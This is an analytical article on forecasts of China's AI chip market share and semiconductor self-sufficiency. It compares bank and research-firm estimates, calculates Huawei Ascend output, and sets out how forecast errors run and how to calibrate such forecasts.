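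Morgan Stanley's original forecast for 2027 may also prove more accurate than it looked in late 2025. Bernstein expects Chinese firms to be able to supply $39 billion of AI chips that year (about RMB 280 billion), close to the RMB 286.5 billion forecast that Morgan Stanley abandoned.

### Market shares for 2024 to 2026

| Estimate | What it covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
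| Morgan Stanley | AI GPUs, by value | 34% | – | – |
| Bernstein | AI chips, apparently by value | up to 34% | 58% | about 80% |
| Unit count attributed to IDC | AI accelerators, by number | – | 41% | – |
| TrendForce, June 2026 | Chips in AI servers | – | 66% | 79% |
| TrendForce, August 2026 | High-end AI chips | – | – | nearly 90% |
| Goldman Sachs | AI chips | – | – | above 50% |

All the percentages are Chinese suppliers' share, but Bernstein's 2024 figure also includes AMD because it is the remainder after Nvidia's 66%. The unit count is from Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, which reports that China bought about 4 million accelerators in 2025, including 2.2 million from Nvidia, 812,000 from Huawei, 265,000 from Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and 160,000 from AMD. The count appears to come from IDC, though Tom's Hardware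 credits the Chinese news site Guancha.cn and TrendForce.

Price differences can't explain why Nvidia has 55% of units but only 40% of the market in Bernstein's estimate. Chan and colleagues put the Chinese price of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with US export rules, at about $12,000. If all 2.2 million Nvidia units had sold at that price, they would have brought in $27 billion, nearly Bernstein's estimate of the whole market. The unit count therefore probably includes cheaper Nvidia products. Wallstreetcn reports that Chinese companies run AI models on consumer graphics cards such as Nvidia's 5090, and counts may differ in whether they include these cards.

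TrendForce's 66% for 2025 consists of 46% for chip suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon and 20% for chips that internet companies design for themselves (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). For 2026, TrendForce expects 56% and 23%.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a more dramatic figure in October 2025, saying that the company's share of the advanced market in China had fallen from about 95% to zero, according to Counterpoint Research's *Can NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China's AI Chip Self-sufficiency Plan?* (2025). He was describing what Nvidia could then officially sell, whereas a calendar-year share also includes chips sold earlier in the year, and some estimates include smuggled ones.

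### Why "above 50%" and "nearly 90%" can both be defended

Goldman Sachs and TrendForce seem to contradict each other about 2026. TrendForce's higher figure, from *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), covers only the high-end market, where Nvidia has barely been able to sell. Nvidia's cheaper and older cards still reach China. Two months earlier, TrendForce's figure for all AI servers was 79%, so the choice of market could account for about 10 points of the gap.

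The choice of denominator accounts for more. Bernstein's numbers show this best, because they include both supply and demand.

| For 2026 | Amount or share |
|---|---|
| Demand for AI chips in China | $37 billion |
| What Chinese firms can supply | $19 billion |
| Share of demand they can meet | 51% |
| Bernstein's forecast of their market share | about 80% |
| Purchases implied by that share | about $24 billion |
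| Demand that nobody meets | about $13 billion |

Chinese firms can supply 80% of the AI chips that buyers obtain while meeting only half of demand, the same effect as the import cut in the earlier hypothetical example. Goldman Sachs hasn't published its definition, but its other estimates for China compare supply with total demand, and its "above 50%" is close to Bernstein's 51%. Goldman's figure would also match TrendForce's 56% for chip suppliers if it excluded the chips that internet companies design for themselves.

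Bernstein also gives two figures for 2028, expecting Chinese firms to be able to supply 104% of demand and to win 93% of the market. Headlines used the 104% figure, but it doesn't mean Chinese buyers would stop importing.

Market share is useful for valuing Nvidia's or Cambricon's stock, but the share of demand met better shows how badly Chinese AI companies lack chips. Evidence from 2026 suggests a serious shortage. Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that domestic chips still can't fully replace Nvidia's H200. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, even though Huawei can't keep up with demand.

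### How analysts estimate Ascend output

Huawei doesn't publish production figures for its Ascend accelerators, so analysts work them out from the supply chain. The calculation starts with silicon dies, the separate pieces that a fab cuts from a wafer:

working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

Zafar reports that, in Morgan Stanley's 2025 note, SMIC would produce 7,000 wafers of AI chips a month, with 78 Ascend 910B dies on each wafer and a yield of 30%. That comes to 7,000 × 12 × 78 × 0.30, or about 1.97 million working dies a year. The more powerful 910C joins two of these dies in one package, so the same wafers would make about 980,000 of those chips.

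SMIC probably didn't run at 7,000 wafers all year. The bank forecast revenue of RMB 58.5 billion, which at its price of RMB 50,000 for a 910B comes to only 1.17 million chips, so 7,000 may be the rate for the end of the year.

The next step is to add the dies Huawei already had. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. That would be enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs.

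Every accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that China had bought 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Analysts take the lower of the die-based and memory-based estimates.

Each input is uncertain, and wafer estimates can differ severalfold. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below to reach 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, four times the 20,000 that Morgan Stanley gives for 12 nm and below. Morgan Stanley's figure covers more nodes and should be larger, so the bank may be counting only wafers for AI chips.

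Yield varies with the design, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei made the dies of its newer Ascend 950 about 40% smaller than those of the 910C. Chan and colleagues put the yield of the inference version, the 950PR, at 30%. With 116 dies on a wafer and two in each chip, that is about 17 finished chips per wafer. Their 70% yield for the 910C probably describes dies from TSMC, because they add an import markup to that chip and none to the 950PR. If so, it doesn't contradict the bank's earlier 30%.

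### Scoring the estimates

| Date | Source | Ascend chips in 2025 | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | US Commerce Department | no more than 200,000 | – |
| 2025 | People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | – |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 910Cs with Chinese HBM |
| September 2025 | Huawei's plans, via Bloomberg | – | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies in all |
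| December 2025 | McGuire, main case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| December 2025 | McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| 2026 | Unit count attributed to IDC | 812,000 | – |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The later counts for 2025 all fall between 800,000 and 812,000 chips, though some may share sources. The Commerce Department's estimate was about a quarter of that. Patel and colleagues were within 1% of the later counts, but they published in September, after two-thirds of the year had passed.

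*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Huawei could not catch Nvidia even on generous assumptions. His generous case for 2025, 800,000 chips or "four times U.S. government estimates", turned out to be almost exactly right. His argument still holds because he had tested that case. But he also cited SemiAnalysis for an estimate of 200,000–300,000 chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis's September report gives 805,000 for that year and 250,000–300,000 for 2026. He may have mixed up the years.

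#### Why the 2025 estimates were too low

The Commerce Department didn't publish its method, but stockpiled parts are the most likely cause. Making 200,000 910C chips takes 400,000 working dies, or about 1,400 wafers a month at Morgan Stanley's 30% yield. That is a fifth of the 7,000 the bank expected from SMIC, so the department must have assumed lower output or yield. It also apparently gave little weight to the stock from TSMC.

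That stock was large enough to explain the whole miss. The 2025 output that Patel and colleagues estimate for Huawei contains about 1.5 million dies. Their 2024 estimate of 507,000 chips adds at most 0.8 million, because most of those chips were single-die 910Bs. The total is at most about 2.3 million, so the 2.9 million TSMC dies alone could have covered both years.

It is still unclear how many of the dies came from TSMC. McGuire suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of them. Patel and colleagues think SMIC made enough in 2025 for a million 910Cs, but that many of those dies had no memory to go with them. If McGuire is right and the department meant only chips with Chinese-made silicon, its figure of 200,000 may not have been too low. But people used the figure to judge how many accelerators Huawei could sell, and for that purpose it was much too low.

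#### Why the 2026 estimates may be too low

Patel and colleagues correctly identified memory as the next limit. They predicted that Huawei would run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and, without more, could not make a million Ascends in 2026. Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million, which matches what Huawei expects, according to the Wall Street Journal.

| Chip | Source of memory | Epoch AI's 2026 estimate |
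|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Remaining Samsung stock and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The forecast for Chinese HBM has held up well. Patel and colleagues thought it would support 250,000–300,000 chips, and Epoch AI's estimate is 240,000. But they wrongly treated HBM as the only memory that mattered. They dismissed the slower memory used in phones as unsuitable for large-scale AI work, but Huawei designed the 950PR around a similar type. The chip is for the early stage of inference, when a model reads the user's prompt, which can run on slower memory.

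The change also makes the number of chips a worse measure of computing power. Chan and colleagues rate the 950PR at 500 trillion operations a second in a standard number format, against 800 trillion for the 910C. Shipments could therefore almost double in 2026 while total computing power rises by much less.

Bloomberg's report on Huawei's plans gave part of the total in dies. The 910C and the 950 use two dies each, so 1.6 million dies is about 800,000 finished chips, roughly half of Epoch AI's current estimate. Anyone who read the 1.6 million as chips would have been close to that estimate by accident.

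Huawei's 2026 total isn't final. The 950DT was due only in the fourth quarter, and it accounts for a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

In 2025 and 2026 Washington and Beijing changed their minds several times about whether Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Washington stops sales of the H20 |
| July 2025 | Washington says it will license the H20 again |
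| August 2025 | Washington asks for 15% of Nvidia's and AMD's sales in China; Beijing discourages H20 purchases |
| September 2025 | Beijing tells its largest technology companies not to buy Nvidia chips |
| December 2025 | Washington agrees to allow the more powerful H200 for a 25% fee |
| First half of 2026 | Nvidia officially ships no new accelerators to China |
| Mid-2026 | Nvidia ships small batches of H200s |

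Washington's July reversal led TrendForce to raise its forecast of the foreign share of China's AI chip purchases from 42% to 49%, according to TrendForce's *China Accelerates AI Chip Independence Drive, Reportedly Aiming 70% Self-Sufficiency by 2027*. The revision was a sensible response to the news, but the foreign share for 2025 turned out to be 34%. If TrendForce used the same definition both times, the revision increased its error from 8 points to 15. The new forecast accounted for Washington's decision but not Beijing's, which came later.

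*High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, a newsletter article from the time, interpreted Beijing's ban as a sign that China could now do without American-designed chips. McGuire thought the refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", because China was short of computing power. The H200 was a fair test of his view, since it was much better than the H20 and Washington had approved it. By mid-2026, H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to ServerNews. Beijing's preference for domestic chips seems to be more than a bargaining position, though continuing shortages could change it. In August TrendForce noted reports that China might ease its restrictions, but called H200 shipments highly uncertain.

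Counterpoint Research estimated in December 2025 that Nvidia could recover 10–25% of the market, depending on which customers Beijing allowed to buy. Bernstein's forecast of 8% looks closer so far. Counterpoint's estimate was still reasonable, because it was explicitly conditional on Beijing allowing purchases, and Beijing has mostly not allowed them.

Bernstein's numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much of the rise in Chinese firms' market share comes from production and how much from policy. Chinese firms had $16 billion of a $27.6 billion market in 2025, and foreign firms had the other $11.6 billion. If foreign sales had stayed at that level in 2026 while Chinese sales rose to $19 billion, the Chinese share would have gone from 58% to 62%. Bernstein expects about 80%. Growth in Chinese production therefore accounts for about 4 points of the rise, and the loss of Nvidia's sales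 accounts for the other 18.

Bernstein may be too cautious about production. TrendForce expects Chinese companies to ship over 83% more high-end AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If their revenue grew that fast and foreign sales didn't change, the increase in production would raise the Chinese share by 14 points to about 72%, still below the 80–90% that analysts expect.

The share could fall just as fast. If Beijing allowed companies to buy 400,000 H200s at about $30,000 each, the Chinese price that Chan and colleagues list, the purchases would total $12 billion and fit within the unmet demand in Bernstein's figures. The Chinese share would drop from 80% to about 53%, even though Huawei and Cambricon would sell as many chips as before. McGuire considered a much larger case of 3 million H200s in 2026. Even at $20,000 each, before import costs, those would cost $60 billion, well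 above Bernstein's estimate of total Chinese demand.

China's AI chip share over the next year or two therefore depends largely on two governments' decisions. A forecast would be more useful if it gave a separate figure for each plausible decision on Nvidia instead of a single percentage.

### City targets for 2027

Some Chinese cities have set their own targets. TrendForce, citing Nikkei, reports that Shanghai wants 70% of the chips in its data centres to be domestic by 2027, and that Beijing wants full independence by the same year. Guiyang, a data-centre hub in the south-west, requires 90% in new facilities.

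Jon Peddie Research's *Chinese AI GPU needs and ambitions* reports that Shanghai's generous definition covers chips that Chinese companies design, manufacture or both, so a Chinese design made by TSMC counts. How hard the target is to meet also depends on whether the city counts all the chips in its data centres or only new purchases. For example, a hypothetical city might have 100 accelerators, 35 of them Chinese, and buy another 100 by 2027, 90 of them Chinese. It would then have 125 Chinese chips out of 200, or 62.5%, and miss a 70% target for all its chips even though 90% of its new purchases were Chinese.

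Beijing's 100% target would likewise require its data centres to remove the Nvidia chips they already have, unless the target covers only new ones. Guiyang's target is the easiest to reach and score, because it applies only to new buildings and officials can enforce it when they approve each building.

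## Find which way the errors run, and why

Readers can correct for a forecaster who keeps missing in the same direction. Chip forecasts miss in fairly regular directions, depending on who is forecasting and what is being forecast. The record doesn't support the popular claims that China always misses its technology targets or that its engineers always surprise everyone.

### The direction by author and quantity

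| Author | What they predict | Usual direction | Size of the miss | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and planning bodies | Share of a market by a set year | Too high | 33 points for China in 2020, about 11 for Europe | Foreign share of Japan's market in 1992 |
| Market-research firms | China's overall rate, about five years ahead | Slightly too high | 1–3 points | Output of Chinese-owned firms, too low |
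| Market-research firms | World fab capacity, about three years ahead | No clear lean | Within 2% | – |
| Banks | Chinese share of the AI chip market | Unstable | 10–44 points between notes | – |
| Sceptics | First demonstration of a chip or machine | Too pessimistic | Years | EUV trial production in 2025, which sceptics rightly doubted |
| Sceptics | Volume production | About right | – | Huawei's 2025 output, about four times the US Commerce Department's upper limit |
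| Companies, officials and trade press | Start dates for factories and production | Too early | 7 months to 6 years | TSMC's first fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto |

IC Insights expected China's overall self-sufficiency rate to rise faster than it did. People often describe market-research firms as accurate but slow to see change, so a reader might have raised the firm's forecast to correct for that. Doing so would have made the forecast less accurate. The firms did underrate change in who made the chips, and probably in mature-node capacity.

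Most of the banks' forecasts are for future years, but the gaps between them already set a lower limit on some of the errors. Morgan Stanley's forecasts range from 38% to 82% for 2027 and from 70% to 86% for 2030. If they all use the same definition, at least one forecast for 2027 must be off by 22 points or more, and at least one for 2030 by 8 points or more, whatever the true rates turn out to be.

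The table can't fully show whether errors come from optimistic forecasters or from quantities that are hard to forecast, because governments mostly publish long-range market shares while research firms publish national rates that move slowly. In a rare direct comparison, the European Commission's own 2024 forecast for 2030 was about 8 percentage points below its target for that year.

The sample is also small. IC Insights' three scored forecasts were all too high, but even three independent forecasts would all be too high one time in eight if high and low errors were equally likely. The sceptics' two wrong forecasts about demonstrations are closely related and count as little more than one. Some definitions also changed midway. China's planners raised their estimate of the 2015 market by 40% between two editions of the same roadmap, so part of any miss against it comes from the change in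 measure.

People also remember wrong forecasts better than accurate ones. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, is famous for underestimating solar power. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland confirmed the underestimates in a study of its outlooks from 1993 to 2022, which they summarised in pv magazine. They also found that the agency had been largely accurate about total energy demand, which gets much less attention. People probably remember chip forecasts in the same way, since a phone that forecasters didn't expect gets more coverage than a half-point rise in the self-sufficiency rate.

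### Officials bend forecasts towards targets

The best evidence that politics pushes official numbers upwards comes from government budgets, where forecasts are frequent and the results are public. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel 2011) compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries. A positive number in the table means officials were too optimistic.

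| Years ahead | Average error, budget balance (% of GDP) | Average error, economic growth (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

An honest forecaster's errors should grow the further ahead the forecast looks, but they should still average close to zero. Frankel suggests that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. American and British deficit forecasts were too optimistic by around 3% of GDP at three years, about the size of the actual deficits, so officials kept predicting that the deficit would soon disappear.

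Much of the optimism in the budget forecasts came from overestimating growth. For each point that growth fell short of the forecast, the budget balance fell short by about half a point. The 1.8-point growth error would therefore account for about 0.9 points, more than half of the three-year budget error. The Green Book has a similar weakness, as its 2017 edition forecast 58% self-sufficiency by assuming that output would grow 21% a year.

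A strict budget rule can make official forecasts more biased, because a government can change a forecast more easily than a budget. Frankel found that forecasts by euro countries, whose Stability and Growth Pact limits deficits to 3% of GDP, were even more biased than those of other countries. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, a later paper on Frankel's Harvard website, most euro countries that broke the limit kept forecasting, every year until the 2010 crisis, that they would soon be back under it.

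The 2017 revision of the Green Book raised the goals despite a lower starting point, which looks like the same behaviour. Kim and VerWey show that expected output in 2030 rose by two-thirds.

There are several objections to this explanation. Most of China's 33-point miss came from the committee's counting method, which need not have been politically motivated. Frankel's sample is mostly European and doesn't include China. He also allows that officials may have an innocent reason for writing a budget they know is too ambitious, hoping that aiming high will produce a better result. Defenders of China's targets make the same argument.

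Governments are not always optimistic. After Chile created budget institutions in 2000 that shielded its forecasters from politicians, its year-ahead growth forecasts were too low by 0.8 percentage points. Canada overestimated its deficits from 1994 to 2004, perhaps because its government had promised a balanced budget and wanted a margin of safety. Officials who expect to be held responsible for a miss may choose a number they can beat. That is a reason to be less impressed by an industry association's report that China beat a 30% equipment goal.

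### Trends hold until a policy breaks them

Solar power is the standard example of forecasters failing to foresee Chinese-led growth. Voronoi's *Global Solar PV Capacity Was 12× a 2010 IEA Projection for 2025* (2026) compares the IEA's 2010 projections, shown below, with what countries had installed.

| End of year | 2010 projection | Actual capacity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 57 GW | 222 GW | 3.9 |
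| 2020 | 110 GW | 710 GW | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 197 GW | 2,383 GW | 12.1 |

The agency publishes a new outlook every year, so it had many chances to correct itself. Instead, according to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, each year it raised the starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that annual installations would stay roughly constant.

Forecasts that hold annual installations at their current level can greatly underestimate growth. Suppose a country installs 100 units this year. A forecaster who assumes the same number every year predicts 1,000 more over ten years, but if installations grow 25% a year, the country adds about 4,160. If that growth continues, the forecast will still be far too low even when the forecaster updates the starting point every year.

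The IEA did eventually make large corrections. In late 2022 it expected 76% more growth in renewables than it had in 2020 (Gabbatiss, 2022, *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*). By then, a reader could reasonably have concluded that any solar forecast should be raised.

In 2026 that rule failed. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF, a research firm, expected 649 GW of new solar in August and cut this to 556 GW in November. The IEA expects a fall from 634 GW in 2025 to 547 GW, the first in more than a decade. The main cause was a Chinese reform that made solar producers sell at market prices, far below what they had been getting. China had made the change the year before, so the policy was already public when BloombergNEF made its August forecast, which was still too high.

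Some critics of the IEA now look too optimistic. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer wrote that annual installations could be expected to reach 1,000 GW between 2025 and 2030. Øvrebø reports that the latest forecasts for 2030 are 632 GW from the IEA and 658 GW from BloombergNEF.

Solar is also an imperfect guide to chips. The IEA's outlooks are scenarios, which describe what would follow from certain policies, and Pielke warns in *Hits and Misses* against reading them as predictions. Nuclear power has trailed every scenario that the agency built around climate goals since 2010. Solar panels are small, standard products that thousands of buyers can install. An advanced fab is closer to a nuclear plant, because both are single large projects that can stall for lack of one component. Mature-node fabs, which use equipment that China can mostly buy, probably fall in between.

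For a more recent comparison, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
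| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. AI researchers did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Todd says he made his own errors partly because he forecast a pace between the old one and the faster one of 2024, but the faster pace continued. He also thought in percentage points, although when progress compounds, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

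China's overall self-sufficiency rate has risen slowly and fairly steadily, so a straight line has been the right way to forecast it. A straight line is less suitable for a narrow product that starts near zero, because its share can rise quickly. Chinese robot makers went from 18% of their home market to 52% in nine years.

Todd also found that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, even though they underestimated what the systems could do. Sceptics of Chinese chipmaking were likewise better at predicting production volume than technical demonstrations. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that one-year forecasts also did much better. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though forecasters were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

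Some forecasts stay accurate despite major policy changes. In January 2021, IC Insights forecast China's overall self-sufficiency rate for 2025 and missed by only a percentage point, even though the United States imposed export controls in October 2022. Those controls mostly affected advanced chips, which Chinese fabs had barely begun to make. But for AI chips, where governments decide who may buy and sell, a trend from before the latest decision is of little use for forecasting.

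### Rivals keep moving

Optimistic forecasts for a country that is catching up tend to assume that the leaders will not advance. The Green Book is an extreme case, because its figures imply that the chip market outside China would be no bigger in 2030 than in 2016. Kim and VerWey add that moving so much production to China would itself disrupt the world market, which the roadmap assumed would grow steadily. Europe's planners made a milder version of the mistake. European capacity is growing only about as fast as everyone else's, so Europe's share is flat.

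This error matters more in chips than in most industries. Harjani (2024), in *Institutional Challenges for China's Chip Industry*, argues that China succeeded in cars but struggled in chips partly because of Moore's Law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. At that pace, a firm that needs six years to match today's best chip will by then face rivals selling chips with eight times as many transistors. Progress has slowed since Moore made the prediction, so the true multiple is smaller, but the firm would still be behind.

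At mature nodes, the technology a country has to match changes little. A 28 nm process does much the same job now as it did ten years ago, so a country that learns it stays caught up. This may be why China's mature capacity has grown at least as fast as research firms forecast while its advanced output lags.

Sceptics instead assume that the country or company trying to catch up will stay as it is. In 2020, for example, IC Insights judged the prospects of the Chinese memory maker CXMT by its budget at the time.

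### Errors that cancel

IC Insights' 2025 forecast of China's rate came out well because its errors in production and demand largely cancelled. How much cancels depends on how closely the two errors move together. For small errors, the percentage error in the rate is roughly the error in production minus the error in demand. If the typical errors are σp for production and σm for demand, the typical error in the rate is:

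σ² = σp² + σm² − 2ρσpσm

Here ρ is the correlation between the two errors, ranging from −1 (they always move in opposite directions) to 1 (they always move together). Suppose a forecaster is typically 20% off on each, for a country whose true self-sufficiency rate is 20%.

| Correlation between the errors | Typical error in the rate | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 28% | 5.7 |
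| −0.5 | 35% | 6.9 |

In normal times the correlation for a whole chip industry is probably high, because a slump in chip prices lowers both amounts. Export controls can turn it negative. If a forecaster doesn't foresee a ban on imports, the measured market is smaller than expected, and domestic firms, with less competition, may sell more than expected. Both errors then push the rate above the forecast. AI chips are the most exposed to this. Even without a new ban, Morgan Stanley's errors for them were unlikely to cancel out, because the bank more than halved its forecast of Chinese sales in 2027 and apparently left its market estimate unchanged.

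This mechanism has no direction of its own, and the cancellation can fail without warning.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A confident forecast of Chinese chip dominance can affect how China's chip industry develops. It can alarm foreign governments into restricting exports, and Beijing can respond with more money and more pressure on companies to buy Chinese. Conditions then differ from those in which the forecast was made.

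Parts of this chain are well documented. Kim and VerWey quote the US Trade Representative, who described China's strategy as creating a "closed-loop" manufacturing system with self-sufficiency at every stage. The US chip industry's association warned that the plans could gradually shut out foreign products. The United States then imposed tariffs in 2018, aimed at goods from the plan's sectors. In 2019 China started a second round of its national chip fund, worth RMB 200 billion, up from RMB 130 billion in the first.

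The claim that controls caused the subsidies is weaker, because the first round dates from 2014, before any of the controls. A larger second round might have come anyway. For several years, the controls were also looser than their reputation suggests. Harjani reports that the United States approved 94% of licence applications in 2020, 88% in 2021 and almost 70% in 2022, and argues that American pressure alone can't explain China's shortfall.

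Harjani puts much of the blame on China's own system, in which state bodies give too much to "paper tigers". The political economist Douglas Fuller used the term for firms that governments favour and foreign analysts fear, although their technical strength is mostly an illusion. If Harjani is right, foreign alarm and Chinese subsidies can both grow without producing much output, and forecasts that assume output rises in line with spending will be too high. Huawei's 2025 shipments are hard to reconcile with a pure version of this theory, though many of those chips contained silicon from TSMC.

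Export controls can push forecast errors in either direction. A ban on selling finished chips to China raises its self-sufficiency rate, as happened with AI accelerators, while a ban on selling it equipment lowers the rate by limiting what Chinese fabs can make. Pielke makes a related point about energy, that the IEA's scenarios affect the futures they describe. The size of the forecasts' effect is unknown, because nobody can rerun the last decade without them.

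### Who needs the number

A project's promoters often need a low cost estimate and an early completion date to win approval. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), by Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, compared estimated and actual costs for 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels. Costs exceeded the estimate in almost nine out of ten projects, and were 28% higher than estimated on average. Honest mistakes should include overestimates as well as underestimates and shrink as planners learn, but the estimates had not improved in 70 years. The researchers concluded that promoters were deliberately misleading the public.

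Schedule forecasts are no more reliable. Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner report in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) that 8.5% of more than 16,000 projects of many kinds finished both on budget and on time. Solar farms had some of the smallest overruns and nuclear plants some of the largest, and Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute the difference mainly to the advantage of repeating small standard units. Of the seven chip factories with a result or a revised date, companies opened two on time, which fits the general pattern.

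Delays don't prove that companies lied about when their fabs would open, because the way governments choose projects can also cause them. Suppose ten companies honestly guess when their fabs will open, some too early and some too late, and a government funds the five with the earliest dates. Those five will be late on average. The US Commerce Department gave priority to projects that could be running by 2030, which favors companies that give early dates, whether out of optimism or calculation.

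Comparing two bodies that forecast the same thing is a better test of incentives. Frankel cites research showing that the White House budget office has been less accurate on growth, inflation and unemployment than the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve, which have no president's programme to promote. Official Japanese growth forecasts were 0.7 percentage points too high 16 months ahead and less accurate than private ones. In 2001, for example, the White House predicted surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped it win tax cuts from Congress. The outlook soon swung to a $5 trillion deficit.

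Forecasters with a stake in the outcome sometimes also know more about it. In Todd's scoring, the leaders of AI companies, who had the most to gain from hype, were only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters with no such stake did far worse. Events the leaders expected in six months took about six to eighteen. The Chinese chip insiders who answered the Huawei-commissioned survey in 2021 had similar access but were badly wrong about 7 nm. They were judging a government goal, whereas the AI leaders were describing products their own staff were building.

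Forecasts from trade associations and chip companies can be biased in either direction, depending on the argument they are making. A toolmaker or chip designer that wants subsidies at home has reason to stress how fast China is advancing. If it wants permission to sell to China, it can forecast high, arguing that China will soon make its own chips anyway, or low, arguing that China is so far behind that sales are harmless. ASML's chief executive put China 10 to 15 years behind while his company was selling it older machines. That estimate may have been sincere, but it also supported the case for allowing those sales.

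Nobody appears to have tested whether banks' business interests distort their self-sufficiency forecasts. Morgan Stanley recommended Chinese AI chip designers in the note with its highest forecast for 2030, which is consistent with such a bias. But it also published large cuts before and after that note, which a bank that only wanted to promote the shares would have had little reason to do. The swings seem more likely to come from forecasting a small, fast-growing market from a few uncertain inputs, such as SMIC's yield and the number of wafers it can spare.

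## Make a calibrated forecast of a self-sufficiency rate

A forecaster can correct for these regular errors in seven steps. The worked example is the industry proposal for China to be 80% self-sufficient by 2030.

| Step | Reason | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the quantity, source and date that will settle the question | Definitions can move a rate by 30 points | Two people could read the same data in 2031 and disagree about who was right |
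| 2. Write down the no-change and trend baselines | They need no judgement and are hard to beat | The forecast is far from both and nobody can say why |
| 3. Look up how similar targets turned out | The record shows how far plans fall short | Someone chose the cases after seeing the results |
| 4. Forecast production and demand separately | Errors in the two can cancel by luck | The forecast needs growth the industry has never achieved |
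| 5. Make a forecast for each plausible policy | One decision can outweigh years of investment | A single number lies between two outcomes and matches neither |
| 6. Set the width of the range from past errors | People tend to make ranges too narrow | Results fall outside 80% ranges far more than one time in five |
| 7. Record, update and score | Nobody remembers old forecasts accurately | Every update moves the same way |

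### Decide what would settle the question

The 80% goal is most naturally measured by Nikkei's rate, the share of China's chip supply that Chinese companies provide, which was 33% in 2024. But nobody has promised to publish that rate for 2030. A usable question would be "By the end of 2031, what share will Nikkei have reported for 2030, using the same definition?" It also needs a substitute in case Nikkei reports nothing. Goldman Sachs' rate by value would work, but it needs a separate forecast because it starts from 14%.

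A well-specified question can still go unscored. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the percentage of SMIC revenue from 28 nm chips* (2021) named SMIC's quarterly reports as the source and ran to the first half of 2025, but it was still unresolved in December 2025. Careful forecasters can also misread how a question defines its metric. Chris Adams, interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, says he sometimes did, and that on a question about the US Space Force's budget he noticed only after reading other people's reasoning.

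### Write down the baselines

The baseline forecast is 33%, which assumes the rate stays at its 2024 level. Nikkei has published only one value, so the trend has to come from other series. The table applies the pace of each series to that 2024 starting point.

| Series | Change | Points a year | Rate in 2030, adding points | Rate in 2030, growing odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC Insights | 10.2% (2010) to 15.9% (2020) | 0.6 | 36% | 40% |
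| Wei Shaojun | 13% (2013) to 41.4% (2022) | 3.2 | 52% | 58% |
| Goldman Sachs (forecast) | 14% (2024) to 37% (2030) | 3.8 | 56% | 64% |
| Needed for the goal | 33% (2024) to 80% (2030) | 7.8 | 80% | 80% |

The last column uses odds, the domestic share divided by the foreign share, because shares tend to grow slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly near the top. A share of 33% is odds of 0.49, and 80% is odds of 4. To reach the goal, the odds would have to rise eightfold in six years, or 42% a year. They rose 5% a year in IC Insights' series and 19% a year in Wei's, and Goldman's forecast implies a rise of 24% a year.

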